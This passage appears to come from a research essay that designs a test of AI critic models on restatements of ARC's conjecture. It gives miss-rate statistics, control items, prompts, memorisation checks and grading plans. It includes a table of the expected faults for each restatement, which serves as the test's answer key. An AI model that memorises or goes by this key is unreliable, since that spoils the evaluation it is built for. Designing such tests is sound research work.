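A critic that catches all 30 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. It would have to catch 59 faults without a miss to bring that upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If it missed three of the 30, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The same calculations apply to false alarms, so the test needs a similar number of sound restatements.

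These calculations assume that the faults are independent. Thirty variants of one conjecture provide much less evidence than thirty separate conjectures, because a critic that finds one trick may be able to use it on every variant.

### An experiment on ARC's drafts

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rejected drafts would be good material for a pilot study because ARC explained why it rejected them. The critic would receive ARC's informal claim, its reasons for wanting explanations of neural networks, and one restatement. The organisers would have to withhold from the critic the part of ARC's post about rejected drafts and the footnotes where ARC admits weaknesses in the final version, because these contain some of the answers.

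| Restatement | What the critic should report |
|---|---|
| ARC's first circuit draft | The verifier can test a few inputs and ignore the advice; random circuits are often constant |
| ARC's second circuit draft | Random circuits are often constant |
| Dunbar and Aaronson's version | The property isn't rare |
| Published version with no time limit on the verifier | The verifier can check every input itself |
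| Published version without the 99% condition | The verifier can accept everything |
| Published version with "n ones" for "n zeros" | No new fault |
| Published version with the 99% condition applied only to circuits without the property | No new fault |
| Published version | No agreed answer |

The two versions with no new fault are controls. Changing zeros to ones is harmless because flipping every bit before and after the circuit turns one version into the other. A critic raises a false alarm if it claims that a control lost something in the rewording. An objection that applies equally to the published version shouldn't count as one, because that version has gaps of its own.

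Each model would see each restatement in a new conversation, without internet access, and repeat the task about five times. The organisers could compare three prompts:

1. List anything in the concern that the restatement has dropped or changed, or report that nothing is missing.
2. Look for a verifier that meets the conditions without using an explanation, or for a reason why the property isn't rare.
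3. Researchers abandoned this restatement. Explain why.

The difference between the first and third prompts would show how much the critic relies on a tip like the one Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra. The third prompt would be untrue for the controls, but using it there would show how often a model invents a fault when told that one exists.

ARC's second draft can also help detect memorised answers. Testing a few inputs defeats the first draft but not the second, so a model that raises this objection to both may be repeating something it has read. The organisers could ask each model, in a separate conversation, what it knows about ARC's rejected drafts. If it can describe them, its results on the altered versions and on Dunbar and Aaronson's version should count for more.

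A critic should get credit only for identifying the actual fault. Saying "the conjecture might be trivially true" is too vague, but describing the verifier that makes it trivial is enough. Human graders should check any objection that isn't in the table, because a critic may find something ARC missed, as the reader who asked about Toffoli gates did. The graders could rate each objection's centrality and strength and multiply the two ratings, as Cooper and colleagues recommend, because raters often disagree about how much of an objection's weakness to count against each. For example, a complaint that 99% is an arbitrary figure might score 0.9 for strength but 0.1 for centrality, giving 0.09.

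An off-the-shelf model would be a risky grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written objections that an expert had considered almost worthless, and to 10% of the human-written ones. Part of the gap may arise because some of the model-written objections in LMCA were selected for having fooled other judges. After training on expert ratings, Qwen gave none of these objections such a high score. People also often recognise a model's writing, so the organisers should rewrite every objection in the same plain style before grading.

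For comparison, complexity theorists who haven't read ARC's post could do the same task under a time limit, along with two groups of computer science students, one of which has the critic's help. The students with help should record their own verdicts before they see the critic's, to show whether its help corrects their mistakes or leads them to abandon correct answers. Each person should see only one of the eight versions, because someone who has found the fault in one will look for it in the next, whereas a model can start each version afresh. With five readers for each version, every group would need 40 people, and 40 complexity theorists would be hard to recruit.
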